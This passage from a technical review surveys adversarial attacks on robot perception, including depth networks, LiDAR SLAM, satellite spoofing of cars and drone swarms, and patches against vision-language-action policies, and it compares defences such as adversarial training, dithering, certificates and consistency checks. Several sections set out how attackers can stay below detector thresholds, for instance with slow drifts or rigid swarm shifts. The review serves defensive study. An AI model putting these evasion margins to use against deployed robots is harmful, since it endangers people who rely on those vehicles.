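Cheng and colleagues tested the method with attacks calculated directly against each trained network. The table gives Monodepth2's mean depth error in metres over 100 backgrounds, with the car 5 to 30 m away. The supervised version was trained on the same kind of altered images, but with the original network's depth estimates as labels.

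| Attack on the car | Original | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the pixels, any colour | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| A third of the pixels, any colour | 9.99 | 0.52 | 2.08 |
| All pixels, by up to 10% of the brightness range | 11.68 | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| All pixels, by up to 20% of the brightness range | 17.10 | 3.46 | 6.14 |
| Patch covering a tenth of the car | 2.71 | 0.39 | 1.35 |

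The headline comparison is between an error of 0.25 m with self-supervised training and 1.18 m for a supervised baseline. That baseline had trained on slight changes to all pixels, so it was less prepared for this attack than the supervised network in the table. Training on true LiDAR depth lowered the supervised error further, to 0.75 m, still three times the self-supervised error.

These errors measure how much a network's distance estimate changes when the car is altered. A network that always placed the car 5 m too far away would score zero, so accuracy on clean images has to be checked separately. On clean KITTI images, the mean error rose slightly, from 2.13 to 2.16 m, and the root mean square error from 4.63 to 4.82 m. Retraining took about ten hours on one graphics card.

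The 0.25 m error was also measured on one particular car, a black BMW that the network had seen in training. The same attack caused errors of 0.65, 1.41 and 1.57 m on three other cars and 1.62 m on a traffic barrier. The original network's errors on these objects were between 4.3 and 6.4 m, so the training still helped a great deal, but a robot will mostly meet objects that were not in its training set. The method also worked on indoor scenes and on Manydepth, a network that can use several video frames, where it reduced the error from 2.68 to 0.30 m.

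The direct attack on the retrained network was adaptive, but it probably did not find the worst case. Cheng and colleagues found that altered pixels made for the supervised network caused an error of 0.29 m on the self-supervised one, slightly more than the 0.25 m from pixels made for the self-supervised network itself. The gap is small, but an attack made with full access to the network should have caused at least as large an error.

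In a physical test, a printed patch on the back of a moving car left a hole in the original network's depth map, but not in the retrained network's. Both networks processed the same scene, so the patch was apparently made to attack the original one. Nobody printed a new patch to attack the retrained network, and the paper gives no error in metres for this test.

*Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to monocular depth networks in general and accounts for mismatched lighting between the pasted car and the street. The main results are unchanged. In both versions, the training attacks only make objects appear farther away. They do not include the opposite error, which an attacker would need to make a car brake for something that seems too close.

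### Rounding away the noise

Retraining a large backbone such as DINOv2 is unattractive because many other modules share it. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) leaves the backbone unchanged and dithers the image before it reaches the backbone. Dithering is an old printing technique that imitates many shades with a few. It rounds each pixel to the nearest of K levels per colour channel and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels not yet processed.

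A simplified form of error-diffusion dithering rounds each pixel to the nearest of three brightness levels (0, 0.5 and 1) and passes the whole rounding error to the next pixel. In a row of pixels with a brightness of 0.3, the first becomes 0.5, which is 0.2 too bright, so the second is treated as 0.1 and becomes 0. Continuing this way gives 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, which averages exactly 0.3. The surface keeps its overall shade, but the fine pattern that the attacker calculated is largely gone. A blur can then smooth out the dots.

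Belousov and colleagues tested this on classification, segmentation, image retrieval, depth and two language tasks. The next table gives the root mean square depth error in metres for a small DINOv2 on the NYU indoor images. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels. PGD is a standard gradient attack. SIA averages gradients over many randomly transformed copies of the image so the noise survives processing. In the last column, the attacker also knows that the defence rounds pixel values.

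| Filter | No attack | PGD | SIA | SIA, aware of rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 6.41 | 4.11 | – |
| Blur only | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Dithering, 5 levels | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 1.96 |

Either step alone provides most of the protection. Against SIA, the blur reduces the error from 4.11 to 0.92 m, three-level dithering reduces it to 0.87 m, and the two together reduce it to 0.80 m. On clean images, the blur raises the error from 0.55 to 0.68 m, while three-level dithering raises it only to 0.59 m. Five-level dithering does not raise the error on clean images, but it protects much less against the attack.

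Against dithering with blur, the aware attack did slightly less damage than the attack that knew nothing of the defence (0.79 against 0.80 m), so it cannot be the best one available and offers little reassurance. When the attacker rounded the image at every step, the attack almost stopped working even on an undefended classifier, whose accuracy rose from 0.4% to 91.6%. Belousov and colleagues avoid relying on that setting by reporting the worst case over ten, but simulating the defence clearly interferes with the attack's own search.

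As Belousov and colleagues describe it, the attack also models the rounding but not the blur, although the blur is easy to include because its gradient is exact. The blur averages over 9 × 9 pixels, which reduces stripes that repeat every 4 pixels to about 3% of their strength but leaves stripes that repeat every 40 pixels at about 94%. Including the blur in the optimisation would therefore steer an attacker towards coarse patterns. Printed patches, which Belousov and colleagues did not test, tend to be coarse already. The dithering result is good evidence that the defence works against noise optimised without the blur, but little evidence that it works against noise optimised with it.

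### Averaging shifted copies

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, avoid blurring the image. They make copies of it, each shifted by a few pixels, run every copy through the first part of the network, shift the resulting features back and average them:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\bigl(\phi(g_i(x))\bigr).$$

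Here $g_i$ shifts the image x, φ computes the features and $A_i$ undoes the shift. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, there are 7 × 7 = 49 copies of the image. The rest of the network runs once, on the averaged features.

The method relies on the scene looking much the same to the network after a small shift, while the noise affects each shifted copy differently. If the errors in the copies were unrelated, averaging 49 of them would reduce the typical error to 1/√49, or 14%. They are not unrelated. Lao and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.09 and 0.41 in the layers of an image classifier. For errors of equal size with correlation ρ, the average shrinks them only to

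$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}.$$

At ρ = 0.36, the value in the last layer, that is about 61%, and further copies would hardly improve it.

The depth results are similarly modest. On NYU images altered by up to 8 brightness levels, the attack raised the root mean square error of a medium-sized DINOv2 model from 0.40 to 0.65 m, and the defence reduced it to 0.56 m. For a larger model, the attack raised the error from 0.37 to 0.59 m, and the defence recovered less than 2 cm. The paper's headline figure for depth, a 68.3% recovery, is for the medium-sized model's squared relative error. The largest errors dominate that measure, so the defence seems to remove some gross mistakes while leaving most ordinary ones.

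For stereo, Lao and colleagues tested their shifted-copies defence on PSMNet, using the noise from *Stereopagnosia* as the attack. With the noise limited to 0.005 per pixel, the defence cut the mean disparity error from 64 to 18 pixels, but 71% of the pixels were still wrong, down from 85%. Randomised smoothing, a simpler method that averages over copies with random noise added, cut the error to 11 pixels at this limit. The shifted copies did better against stronger attacks.

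Lao and colleagues report an adaptive attack only for image classification. On an adversarially trained network, the averaging raised accuracy under attack from 46.4% to 55.2%. An attacker with the gradients of all the copies reduced this to 52.4%, so about two thirds of the gain survived. This is better evidence than most filters have, but it covers only small images of ten kinds of object, and there is no equivalent test for depth or stereo.

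The paper also counts the extra computing resources an attacker needs as protection. An adaptive attack on one small image needed 10.6 GB of memory instead of 0.35 GB. That would slow down a hobbyist, but larger graphics cards have that much memory, and an attacker can reduce the requirement by processing the copies in turn. An attacker can also prepare a patch weeks in advance, while the robot has to process each image in time to act on it. Using 49 copies raised the processing time of a standard classifier from 0.095 to 0.158 seconds, and a car at 10 m/s travels about 60 cm in the additional time. Classification accuracy on clean images rose slightly, by 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet. There is no such comparison for depth.

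### What a certificate promises

A certificate replaces the attacker's search with a proof. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, define one for the two-stage route to an object's pose, in which a network finds keypoints and a PnP solver calculates the pose from them. Let Ψ stand for both stages together and $\mathcal X$ for a set of images. The certificate promises that

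$$|r(\hat R) - r(R)| \le \epsilon_r, \qquad |\hat t - t| \le \epsilon_t \qquad \text{for every } X \in \mathcal X,\quad (\hat R,\hat t) = \Psi(X),$$

where r converts a rotation into three angles and the limits apply to each axis separately. This differs from the certifiably optimal solvers described earlier, which prove that a pose is the best fit to keypoints that may themselves be false.

The promise is only as wide as the set $\mathcal X$. Luo and colleagues build it from an original image $X_0$ and a few altered versions, and include every mixture of them:

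$$\mathcal X = \Bigl\{\sum_{i=0}^{n}\alpha_i X_i \;:\; \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1\Bigr\}.$$

The example is an airliner on the ground, photographed from above, with 23 keypoints. The altered versions add vehicles, people or 3 × 3 squares of random pixels, change the brightness by one or two levels, or change the contrast slightly. For brightness, the mixtures include every intermediate shade, as one would want. But mixing a picture that has a truck with one that doesn't produces a half-transparent truck in the same place. The set excludes a solid truck one metre further along, and it also excludes changes of viewpoint.

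This scheme works poorly for adversarial patches. To cover every possible pattern on just 10 × 10 pixels, the engineer would have to list 2³⁰⁰ altered images, one for each combination of extreme colour values. The certificates therefore cover disturbances that someone has anticipated, but not every pattern an attacker could choose.

### From an allowed pose error to allowed keypoint errors

Neural network verifiers can prove statements about a network's output, but not about a pose that a separate solver calculates from it. Luo and colleagues therefore translate the limits on the pose into limits on the keypoints that the network outputs.

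1. They approximate the solver by a linear formula, δξ = M δv, which gives the change in the six pose numbers for small shifts δv of the keypoints. The limits on the pose then become a set of inequalities, $P\,\delta v \le b$.
2. Within the region that these inequalities allow, they fit a large box. The box gives each keypoint its own horizontal and vertical limits, which hold whatever the other keypoints do.
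3. They divide the network's score map for each keypoint into cells. If a keypoint may move by 3 pixels, the cells are 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 pixels wide, with one of them centred on the true position.
4. The verification tool tries to prove that this central cell has the highest average score for every image in $\mathcal X$.

The last step has the same form as proving that a classifier never changes its label, which is the kind of proof verification tools were built for. Luo and colleagues applied the scheme to networks with up to 12 million parameters.

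The linear formula is accurate only for small errors, but the experiments allow rotations of 10 degrees per axis in the basic setting. This weakens the guarantee, because some keypoint errors inside the box may produce a pose outside the limits. Luo and colleagues address this by sampling, which gives a measured probability rather than a proof.

The cells are also a substitute for the network's real last step, and the two agree only if the score map is symmetric with a single peak. Luo and colleagues found this was nearly true of the thousands of images they checked, but an attack might create a second peak. Suppose 60% of the score is at column 100, the correct position, and 40% is at column 200. The highest cell is still the correct one, so the proof would succeed. But one of the two versions of the network they consider returns the average position, column 140, which is 40 pixels off.

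### The price of separate limits

Giving every keypoint its own limits is safe but wasteful, as the object from the grasping example shows. It is 10 cm wide and 1 m from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels. Let two keypoints mark its left and right edges, and let $\delta_L$ and $\delta_R$ be their horizontal errors. If the robot can tolerate 2 cm in distance and 2 cm sideways, the errors have to satisfy

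$$|\delta_R - \delta_L| \le 1.2, \qquad \tfrac12\,|\delta_L + \delta_R| \le 12 \quad \text{pixels}.$$

Separate limits must hold even when the keypoints move in opposite directions, so each keypoint may move by only 0.6 pixels. If both move 5 pixels to the right, the certificate fails even though the pose is still acceptable, with the correct distance and a sideways error of just 8 mm. The box of separate limits covers 1.4 of the 57.6 square pixels that the robot could tolerate, or 2.5%.

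Joint verification avoids this loss by checking the inequalities for all keypoints together. In the example, the tool would have to bound the difference $\delta_R - \delta_L$ over all images in the set, instead of bounding each error separately and assuming the worst combination. Luo and colleagues chose separate limits because the verification tools of the time could not handle dependencies between keypoints. Joint limits matter most for disturbances that shift the whole object slightly in the image. They would let the proof succeed in more of the cases where the network is already robust, but would not make the network more robust.

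### Depth maps, trajectories and policies

The certification work that Luo and colleagues reviewed in 2024 covers keypoints in images and point clouds, an aircraft's position relative to a runway, and some simple controllers, but not depth maps or visual odometry. The depth defences by Cheng, Belousov and Lao and their colleagues also have no certificates.

Randomised smoothing, which Lao and colleagues used only as a practical comparison, could in principle supply a bound for depth. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and take the median of the estimated depths at a pixel. If an attacker changes the image by at most ε, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, the new median must lie between the percentiles

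$$\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$$

of the original estimates, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = σ these are the 16th and 84th percentiles, which could be a useful range. But changing every value in a 640 × 480 colour image by 3 of 255 levels gives ε = 11.3. Even with heavy noise of σ = 0.25, the ratio is 45, and the percentiles are so extreme that the bound is empty. A patch is no easier, because 100 pixels that change from black to white already give ε = 17.3.

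For odometry, the bounds would also have to remain tight enough to be useful when added up over a whole path. Because heading errors accumulate, a certificate that limited them to 0.05 degrees for each metre travelled would still allow a sideways error of 4.4 m after 100 m. The real error might be much smaller, but the certificate could not rule out that every small error points the same way, which is what an attacker would aim for.

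A robot policy that outputs movements has no keypoints to bound, so a certificate has to limit the movement itself. If it guarantees each step of a gripper to within 5 mm, the errors could still add up to 20 cm over forty steps, unless the proof also accounts for how the policy corrects earlier errors using new images. Such a proof has to cover the images that the robot would receive after each wrong movement. Luo and colleagues found few studies that verified a closed loop directly from camera images, and those mainly concerned runway landing and lane tracking, where the scene is simple enough to describe with a formula.

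## Checking measurements against each other

A driverless car that receives false satellite signals can still see the lane markings. If its estimated position is in the middle of the lane but its camera shows the left wheels on the line, at least one of the two must be wrong. A consistency check is a test of whether independent measurements of the same quantity agree. For two measurements a and b, the software calculates the residual and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold τ:

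$$r_t = a_t - b_t, \qquad \text{alarm if } |r_t| > \tau .$$

The check does not depend on what the attacker's pattern looks like, but it assumes that the attacker does not control both measurements. An attacker who adds α to one and β to the other changes the residual by α − β, which is zero if the two errors are equal.

The threshold must also be larger than the disagreement that occurs in normal operation and smaller than the error that does harm. If two position estimates often differ by 60 cm and an error of 50 cm puts a wheel over the line, no threshold can prevent both false alarms and accidents.

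### Where the second measurement comes from

A robot can compare a new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes how PX4, an autopilot for drones, does this. PX4 calculates a test ratio from the gap between the predicted and the measured state, ignores the measurement if the ratio exceeds 1, and treats prolonged rejection as a sign of spoofing or a faulty sensor. The prediction depends on the earlier measurements, which the attacker may also have falsified.

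A second view can expose a flat picture. For example, a depth network might place a photographed car at 15 m when the photograph hangs on a wall 3 m away. If the robot moves 0.5 m sideways and its camera has a focal length of 700 pixels, a point at 15 m should shift by 23 pixels in the image, but the photograph shifts by 117.

A robot can check one sensor against another, such as the satellite receiver against the lane camera. It can also check a sensor against its own motion, as measured by wheel encoders, an inertial unit or the angle sensors in an arm's joints. A printed pattern cannot change these motion readings. Robots that work together can also compare their observations.

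### A drift too slow for the alarm

Comparing two measurements at each step can miss small errors that add up. Suppose a robot measures how far it has moved at each step with both LiDAR and inertial data, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 0.5 m. An attack that shifts the LiDAR estimate by 0.1 m per step never triggers the alarm, but after 40 steps the position is wrong by 4 m. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) similarly notes that attackers who know of a monitor can reduce the falsification until it looks normal.

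Adding up the residuals helps. A common method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, calculates

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + |r_t| - b\bigr)$$

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit. The constant b is the disagreement that the software tolerates at every step. With b = 0.05 m and a limit of 0.5 m, the drift of 0.1 m per step adds 0.05 m to the sum each time and triggers the alarm at the eleventh step, when the position is wrong by 1.1 m. But a drift of 0.05 m per step adds nothing, and the error still reaches 2 m after 40 steps. The designer cannot simply set b to zero, because inertial data also drift without an attack.

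A sensor that measures position directly can limit the total error. If a lane camera is accurate to 0.3 m and the alarm threshold is 0.6 m, the sideways error cannot exceed 0.9 m without triggering an alarm, however slowly it grows.

Comparing measurements between robots doesn't provide an absolute position reference. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated drones that measure the distances between one another by radio. If false satellite signals shift every drone's reported position 3 m east, the positions still fit the measured distances. Their reproduction of a published detector flagged a slow shift of the whole swarm only 1.7% of the time, below its 5% false-alarm rate.

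An independent reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, makes the shift detectable, but only down to a limit that depends on the reference's own drift. Let the reference drift by up to γ per second over a flight of T seconds, and let the attack begin at time $t_s$ and shift the positions by v per second. In the worst case both move in the same direction, so the gap at the end is only $v(T-t_s) - \gamma T$. The threshold must be at least γT, or the drift alone would set off the alarm. The attack therefore triggers it only if

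$$v > \frac{2\gamma}{1 - t_s/T}.$$

With a drift of 1 cm/s and an attack that starts 50 seconds into a 200-second flight, the limit is 2.7 cm/s. An attacker who stays just below it can shift the swarm by 4 m. In the simulations, measurement noise raised the limit by about 1.3 cm/s, and an attack that started slowly and then sped up took 5.7 times as long to detect.

### False alarms and recovery

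A robot that runs ten checks a second runs 36,000 an hour. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 36 false alarms an hour. If a real attack occurs once in 1,000 hours of driving, the robot raises 36,000 false alarms for each true one.

Requiring three alarms in a row would add 0.2 seconds of delay and, if the errors were independent, reduce false alarms to about one every three years. But the errors are rarely independent. A worn lane marking, for example, can mislead a camera for several seconds, causing all three checks to fail together.

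How many false alarms a robot can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. Ignoring one position estimate does little harm, but emergency braking on a motorway is itself dangerous.

Detecting an attack does not give a robot its correct position. In one of Park and Yoo's simulations, a monitor of each drone's inertial and satellite data detected the slow shift in all 20 attacked runs at every speed tested, and raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. To recover the correct positions, Park and Yoo reconstructed the formation from the distances between drones and aligned it with the few drones that had an independent reference. This reduced an error of about 10 m to a median of 0.39 m, but the method fails if the attacker controls most of the references.

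### Inertial data against LiDAR

Nagata and colleagues published a defence, ISD-SLAM, together with their moving-wall attack in March 2026. It compares the motion estimated by LiDAR SLAM with dead reckoning, which calculates the motion from inertial sensors or wheel encoders alone. The alarm depends on

$$D = w_1\,E_{\text{orientation}} + w_2\,E_{\text{speed}},$$

where the two errors measure the disagreement in direction and in speed. Nagata and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold on one simulated course and tested them on others.

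FAST-LIO2, the SLAM system they protected, combines inertial data with the scan, whereas ISD-SLAM keeps a separate estimate that a false scan cannot affect.

When the alarm goes off, ISD-SLAM discards the SLAM output and continues by dead reckoning. After the attack, it restarts SLAM and joins the new trajectory to the old one. Nagata and colleagues assume a constant velocity between the alarm and the restart, which is reasonable for a short gap on a straight road. But if a robot moving at 2 m/s turned 90 degrees when the alarm went off and SLAM restarted five seconds later, its estimated position would be off by 14 m.

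In simulation, the detector caught 97% of the attacked cases, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The second figure depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half of the test cases were attacks, the detector raised false alarms in about 4% of the cases without an attack. If only one case in a thousand were an attack, the same false-alarm rate would mean that only about 2% of alarms were correct.

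In these simulations, switching to dead reckoning prevented the sharp rise in position error. The real-world experiment tested only the attack, and Nagata and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about ISD-SLAM. Their false wall moved at almost 10 m/s, which probably made the attack easy to detect. A wall that shifted the position estimate by only 10 cm/s would cause an error of 4 m in 40 seconds, and the disagreement in speed might be no larger than the inertial unit's normal error.

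According to the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), attackers can also defeat inertial detectors of satellite spoofing by tracking the target's motion from outside and continually adjusting the false signal to match it.

### Lane markings against satellite spoofing

LD³, a lane-based defence against FusionRipper that Shen and colleagues presented in 2023, measures the car's distance from the centre of the lane twice, once from the fused position and a detailed map and once from the lane lines in the camera image. It raises an alarm when the cumulative sum of the difference between the two grows too large. LD³ checks the fused position rather than the raw satellite position because satellite positions are noisy even without an attack.

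In normal driving, the two distances never differed by more than 0.6 m, so Shen and colleagues set b to 0.6 m and the limit for the sum to 0.1 m. The detector caught all 562 attacks, which started at different times in four recordings of real drives, and raised no false alarms. They chose these settings on the same recordings, so the result is somewhat optimistic. The detector also made no errors on a 25 km night drive, which had 98 segments with an attack and 98 without.

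The recorded tests may also make detection look earlier than it would be on the road. When a false position is 0.36 m to the left, the test treats the car as having already steered 0.36 m to the right but leaves the false position unchanged, so the gap between the car and its false position is 0.72 m. In a real car, the steering would bring the estimated position back to the centre, and the gap would be only 0.36 m.

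Closed-loop tests do not have this problem. In a simulator, LD³ detected the attack in all 40 runs and stopped the car within its lane, while the undefended car left the road or hit an obstacle. On a car-sized test vehicle in a car park, the largest deviation at 4 m/s was 0.36 m with the defence and 2.59 m without it. In this physical test, Shen and colleagues derived the lane position from a map and the vehicle's true position, not from a camera, so the test is stronger evidence for the response than for the detection.

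How a car responds to an alarm is as important as the alarm itself. Cars were travelling at an average of 27.3 m/s when the detector caught the highway attacks, and a car braking at 4 m/s² from that speed travels another 93 m before it stops. On one highway recording the detector caught every attack, but a car that kept steering by the false position while braking would still have drifted by more than the attacker's goal of 1.9 m in over 75% of cases. While the car brakes, LD³ steers by a combination of the camera and the fused position, and gives less weight to whichever has recently put the car farther from the centre of the lane. With this rule no attack reached its goal, although four cars on the highway recordings briefly touched or crossed a lane line before they stopped inside the lane.

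Shen and colleagues also calculated how far sideways an attacker could move the car while staying below the threshold. With a perfect lane camera, the undetected offset is at most 0.7 m, about enough to touch the line. An attacker who could exploit a rare camera error could reach 1.29 m. The slow attack is limited because the lane lines fix the car's sideways position. The lines don't show how far along the road the car is, so LD³ would not detect an error in the car's estimated distance to a junction.

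An attacker can also target the lane camera. When Shen and colleagues replayed the effect of a printed road patch that misleads lane detectors, the car stayed in its lane while it braked. They excluded simultaneous attacks on the camera and the satellite receiver, arguing that nobody had coordinated the two and that an attacker could not predict where to put the patch. These are good reasons to expect such attacks to be difficult, but it is still an assumption that one measurement will be free of tampering.

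The choice of second measurement also matters. Shen and colleagues adapted SAVIOR, a defence for drones and small rovers that predicts the vehicle's motion from its control commands, and tested it on car recordings for comparison. It did little better than guessing. On a winding local route, its motion model was wrong by more than 1 m on average after one second, and an error of less than 0.5 m can take a car out of a narrow lane. SAVIOR works on drones because attacks on them have to cause much larger errors, about 50 m in one earlier test.

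### When a poor detector still helps

*Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* examines how accurate an attack detector must be to improve navigation. Place-recognition systems compare images by their descriptors, which are long lists of numbers that a network calculates from each image.

The researchers changed part of the robot's descriptor in four ways. They overwrote values with one constant, with random numbers, with values from an earlier image, or with values from one of the stored images. The first two had little effect, because random changes rarely make a descriptor resemble any particular place. Copying from a stored image was the most damaging. Suppose a robot at place A has a descriptor q that matches the stored one exactly, and the attacker replaces a share s of its values with those of place B. Then, on average,

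$$\lVert q-A\rVert^2 = s\,\lVert A-B\rVert^2, \qquad \lVert q-B\rVert^2 = (1-s)\,\lVert A-B\rVert^2,$$

so the robot mistakes A for B once the attacker has replaced more than half of the values. Two images of one place never match exactly, which lowers this limit. In the experiments, errors rose sharply when the attacks changed between 40% and 50% of the values.

These attacks require access to the robot's internal data. In a separate test, the researchers altered the images themselves with a single gradient step against the network MixVPR. The share of images MixVPR matched to the right place fell from 86% to 25%. The same images lowered the scores of three other networks by only 11 to 22 percentage points.

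This work used random numbers with a chosen accuracy in place of working detectors. The simulated robot could drive at two speeds. In each part of the route, each image had a 10% chance of being attacked at one speed and a 70% chance at the other, and the robot was not told which speed was safer. It rejected every position estimate that the detector flagged. After ten alarms, it tried each speed for ten images and continued at the one with fewer alarms.

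A detector that caught 75% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 25% of the normal images roughly halved the mean position error. For one network, the error fell from 0.83 to 0.42 m indoors and from 1.03 to 0.49 m outdoors. Even such a poor detector helps because, in a trial of ten images, it raises about six alarms at the dangerous speed and three at the safe one, and this difference is often large enough to choose the right speed. A detector that flags half of all images, attacked or not, raises five alarms at either speed and provides no information.

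The median error hardly changed, because most estimates were accurate even under attack. The maximum error stayed at about 35 m indoors and 80 m outdoors in most tests, because one missed attack is enough to cause an error that large. A robot that can average over many estimates would therefore benefit, but one that acts on a single bad match may still have an accident.

The scenario also favours the detector by assuming that its mistakes are independent from image to image. A real detector that misses a pattern once will probably miss it again. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 25% means 9,000 false alarms an hour. That is acceptable if the robot responds to an alarm by skipping an estimate, but it would make the detector useless for triggering the brakes.

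### Joint readings against the camera image

A robot arm measures the angles of its own joints, so its software can calculate where the arm should appear in the camera image. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, compare this with where the policy's image network detects the arm. They divide the image into small squares and measure how closely the network's features for each square resemble those of the robot rather than the background. The discrepancy is

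$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of the robot-like evidence in square k and $d_k$ is the distance from that square to the nearest one that should show the arm. If 70% of the evidence lies on the arm and 30% on a patch 100 pixels away, D is 55 pixels.

After an alarm, the software finds the regions that contribute most to the discrepancy. It skips those where the arm should be and hides the others from the network's attention layers one at a time, until D falls below the threshold or the software reaches a set limit. The method needs a calibrated camera and a 3D model of the robot, but no retraining.

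On a real robot arm, the policy had to put a yellow toy duck into a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 of 20 with an adversarial patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence. The detector recognised the attack in all 20 defended trials. The test covered only one task and one kind of patch, and with 20 trials the true success rate with the defence could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

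In broader tests in simulation, OpenVLA completed between 40% and 75% of tasks under eight attacks with the defence, and 10% or less without it. When there was no attack, the defence changed OpenVLA's success rate by no more than three percentage points.

One of the eight attacks added a picture of a second robot arm. Detectors that look only for unusual image content struggled with it because an arm looks natural in this setting. Researchers often score a detector by the probability that it rates an attacked image as more suspicious than a normal one, and guessing scores 0.5. On OpenVLA, the five image-only detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.78, and the joint check scored 0.97.

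Wang and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks on OpenVLA in simulation. One patch had to leave the features of the real arm intact, and the other had to keep D low while it disrupted the policy. In both cases, patches that met these conditions closely did little more harm than random noise, and more harmful ones were detected. This is the best evidence from adaptive attacks for any of the checks on a manipulator, but both patches came from the same earlier attack, which tends to produce a false arm.

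Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the check does not protect against attacks that leave the arm's appearance unchanged. The textured mustard bottle in Lee and colleagues' experiment might be such an attack.

### Agreement among robots

Cars that share sensor data can see round corners, but one of them may send false data. Li, Fang and colleagues, in *Among Us*, presented ROBOSAC in 2023, a defence that applies the idea of RANSAC to robots. They tested it on the detection of objects in LiDAR data and not on pose or depth. The procedure has four steps:

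1. The car detects objects from its own data alone.
2. It picks a few teammates at random and repeats the detection with their data included.
3. It compares the two sets of bounding boxes. If they are similar enough, it accepts the joint result.
4. Otherwise it tries another group. If no group passes, it relies on its own data.

If a share η of the teammates are attackers and the car wants s honest ones, it needs about

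$$N = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\bigl(1-(1-\eta)^s\bigr)}$$

attempts to find such a group with probability p. For η = 0.2, s = 3 and p = 0.99, this gives 7 attempts. The formula is slightly too optimistic for a small team. With one attacker among five teammates, a random group of three is honest 40% of the time, not 51%, so seven attempts succeed with a probability of 97%.

The car alone detected objects with an average precision of 63.5 out of 100. Under attack, the figure was 39.7 when the car accepted data from all its collaborators and 77.3 when it used ROBOSAC, which kept most of the benefit of cooperation.

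Unlike adversarial training, ROBOSAC does not need to know the attack in advance. A network trained on one kind of attack scored 75.6 against that kind but only 43.2 against another, while ROBOSAC scored 77.9 and 74.5 against the same two kinds. ROBOSAC assumes that false data change the detections substantially. Li and colleagues concede that a subtler attack could pass, but they did not test one. For example, an attacker might add a single false car behind a corner, where the victim's own data cannot contradict it.

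### Does the principle carry over?

The table compares the five defences. Most of them use sensors that the robot already has.

| Defence | Protected module | Attack in the tests | Equipment | Response to an alarm | Adaptive attack tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISD-SLAM | LiDAR SLAM | Moving false wall | Inertial unit or wheel encoders | Dead reckoning, then restart | No |
| LD³ | Fused position of a car | False satellite positions | Camera and lane map | Stop in the lane | Yes, by calculation and replay |
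| Simulated detectors | Place recognition | Altered descriptors | Not specified | Reject the estimate, change speed | No |
| Joint check | Manipulation policy | Patches, picture of an arm | Joint sensors, calibrated camera | Hide image regions | Yes, in simulation |
| ROBOSAC | Shared object detection | Altered messages | Radio link | Try other teammates | No |

None of these detectors would work unchanged on another module, because each relies on measurements suited to its own task, such as lane-camera images for checking a car's position in its lane or joint angles for checking where a gripper has located a bottle. Even on the same module, the thresholds depend on the sensors and the route. Nagata and colleagues say the right weights for ISD-SLAM are hard to find when the route is unknown.

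The case for a common principle is that any attack, however it produces the error, can pass a check only if the false geometry agrees with a measurement the attacker has not falsified. An attacker can try to evade the detector for unusual textures in visual SLAM by changing the pattern, but to evade a consistency check, the attacker has to reduce the error or falsify the second measurement too. The adaptive tests of LD³ and the joint check are consistent with this, since staying undetected limited the harm in both.

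This suggests the principle will generalise, but only where the second measurement is independent and accurate enough. SAVIOR's prediction was independent of the satellite signal but too inaccurate for a car. VGGT's depth and pose outputs are not independent of each other. An inertial unit is accurate over a few seconds but not over several minutes, so it is suited to detecting attacks that cause sudden errors but needs an absolute reference to detect those whose errors build up slowly.

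A conflict between two measurements does not show which of them is false, as the theory of sparse observability explains. ISD-SLAM avoids having to decide by assuming that the inertial data have not been tampered with, and LD³ avoids it by stopping the car. Neither solution suits every robot. A drone cannot stop in mid-air without an estimate of its own motion, so it needs a third measurement or a way to land that does not depend on the first two.
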